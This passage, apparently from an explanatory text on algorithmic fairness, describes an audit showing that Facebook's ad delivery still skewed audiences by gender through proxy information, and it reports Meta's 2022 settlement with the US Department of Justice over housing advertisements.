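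Sapiezynski and colleagues do not accuse Facebook of implementing the settlement incorrectly. The remaining information about users' behaviour was evidently enough to reproduce the skew, much as district served as a proxy for group in the lending example. The audit cannot show which information was responsible, because outsiders cannot access the algorithm. It also does not show whether hiding gender from the *representation* would have worked better, since Facebook only withheld inputs.

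Even a perfectly balanced audience would not have guaranteed that men and women saw the same job advertisements, because Facebook also predicts which members of an audience will find each one relevant. Sapiezynski and colleagues sent two job advertisements to the same audience, built from random Americans. The people who saw the one for supermarket jobs were 72% women, while those who saw the one for jobs in artificial intelligence were 66% men.

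In a 2022 settlement with the US Department of Justice, Facebook's parent company, Meta, agreed to stop using Special Ad Audiences for housing advertisements. It also agreed to build a system to reduce differences between the people eligible to see a housing advertisement and the people who see it.
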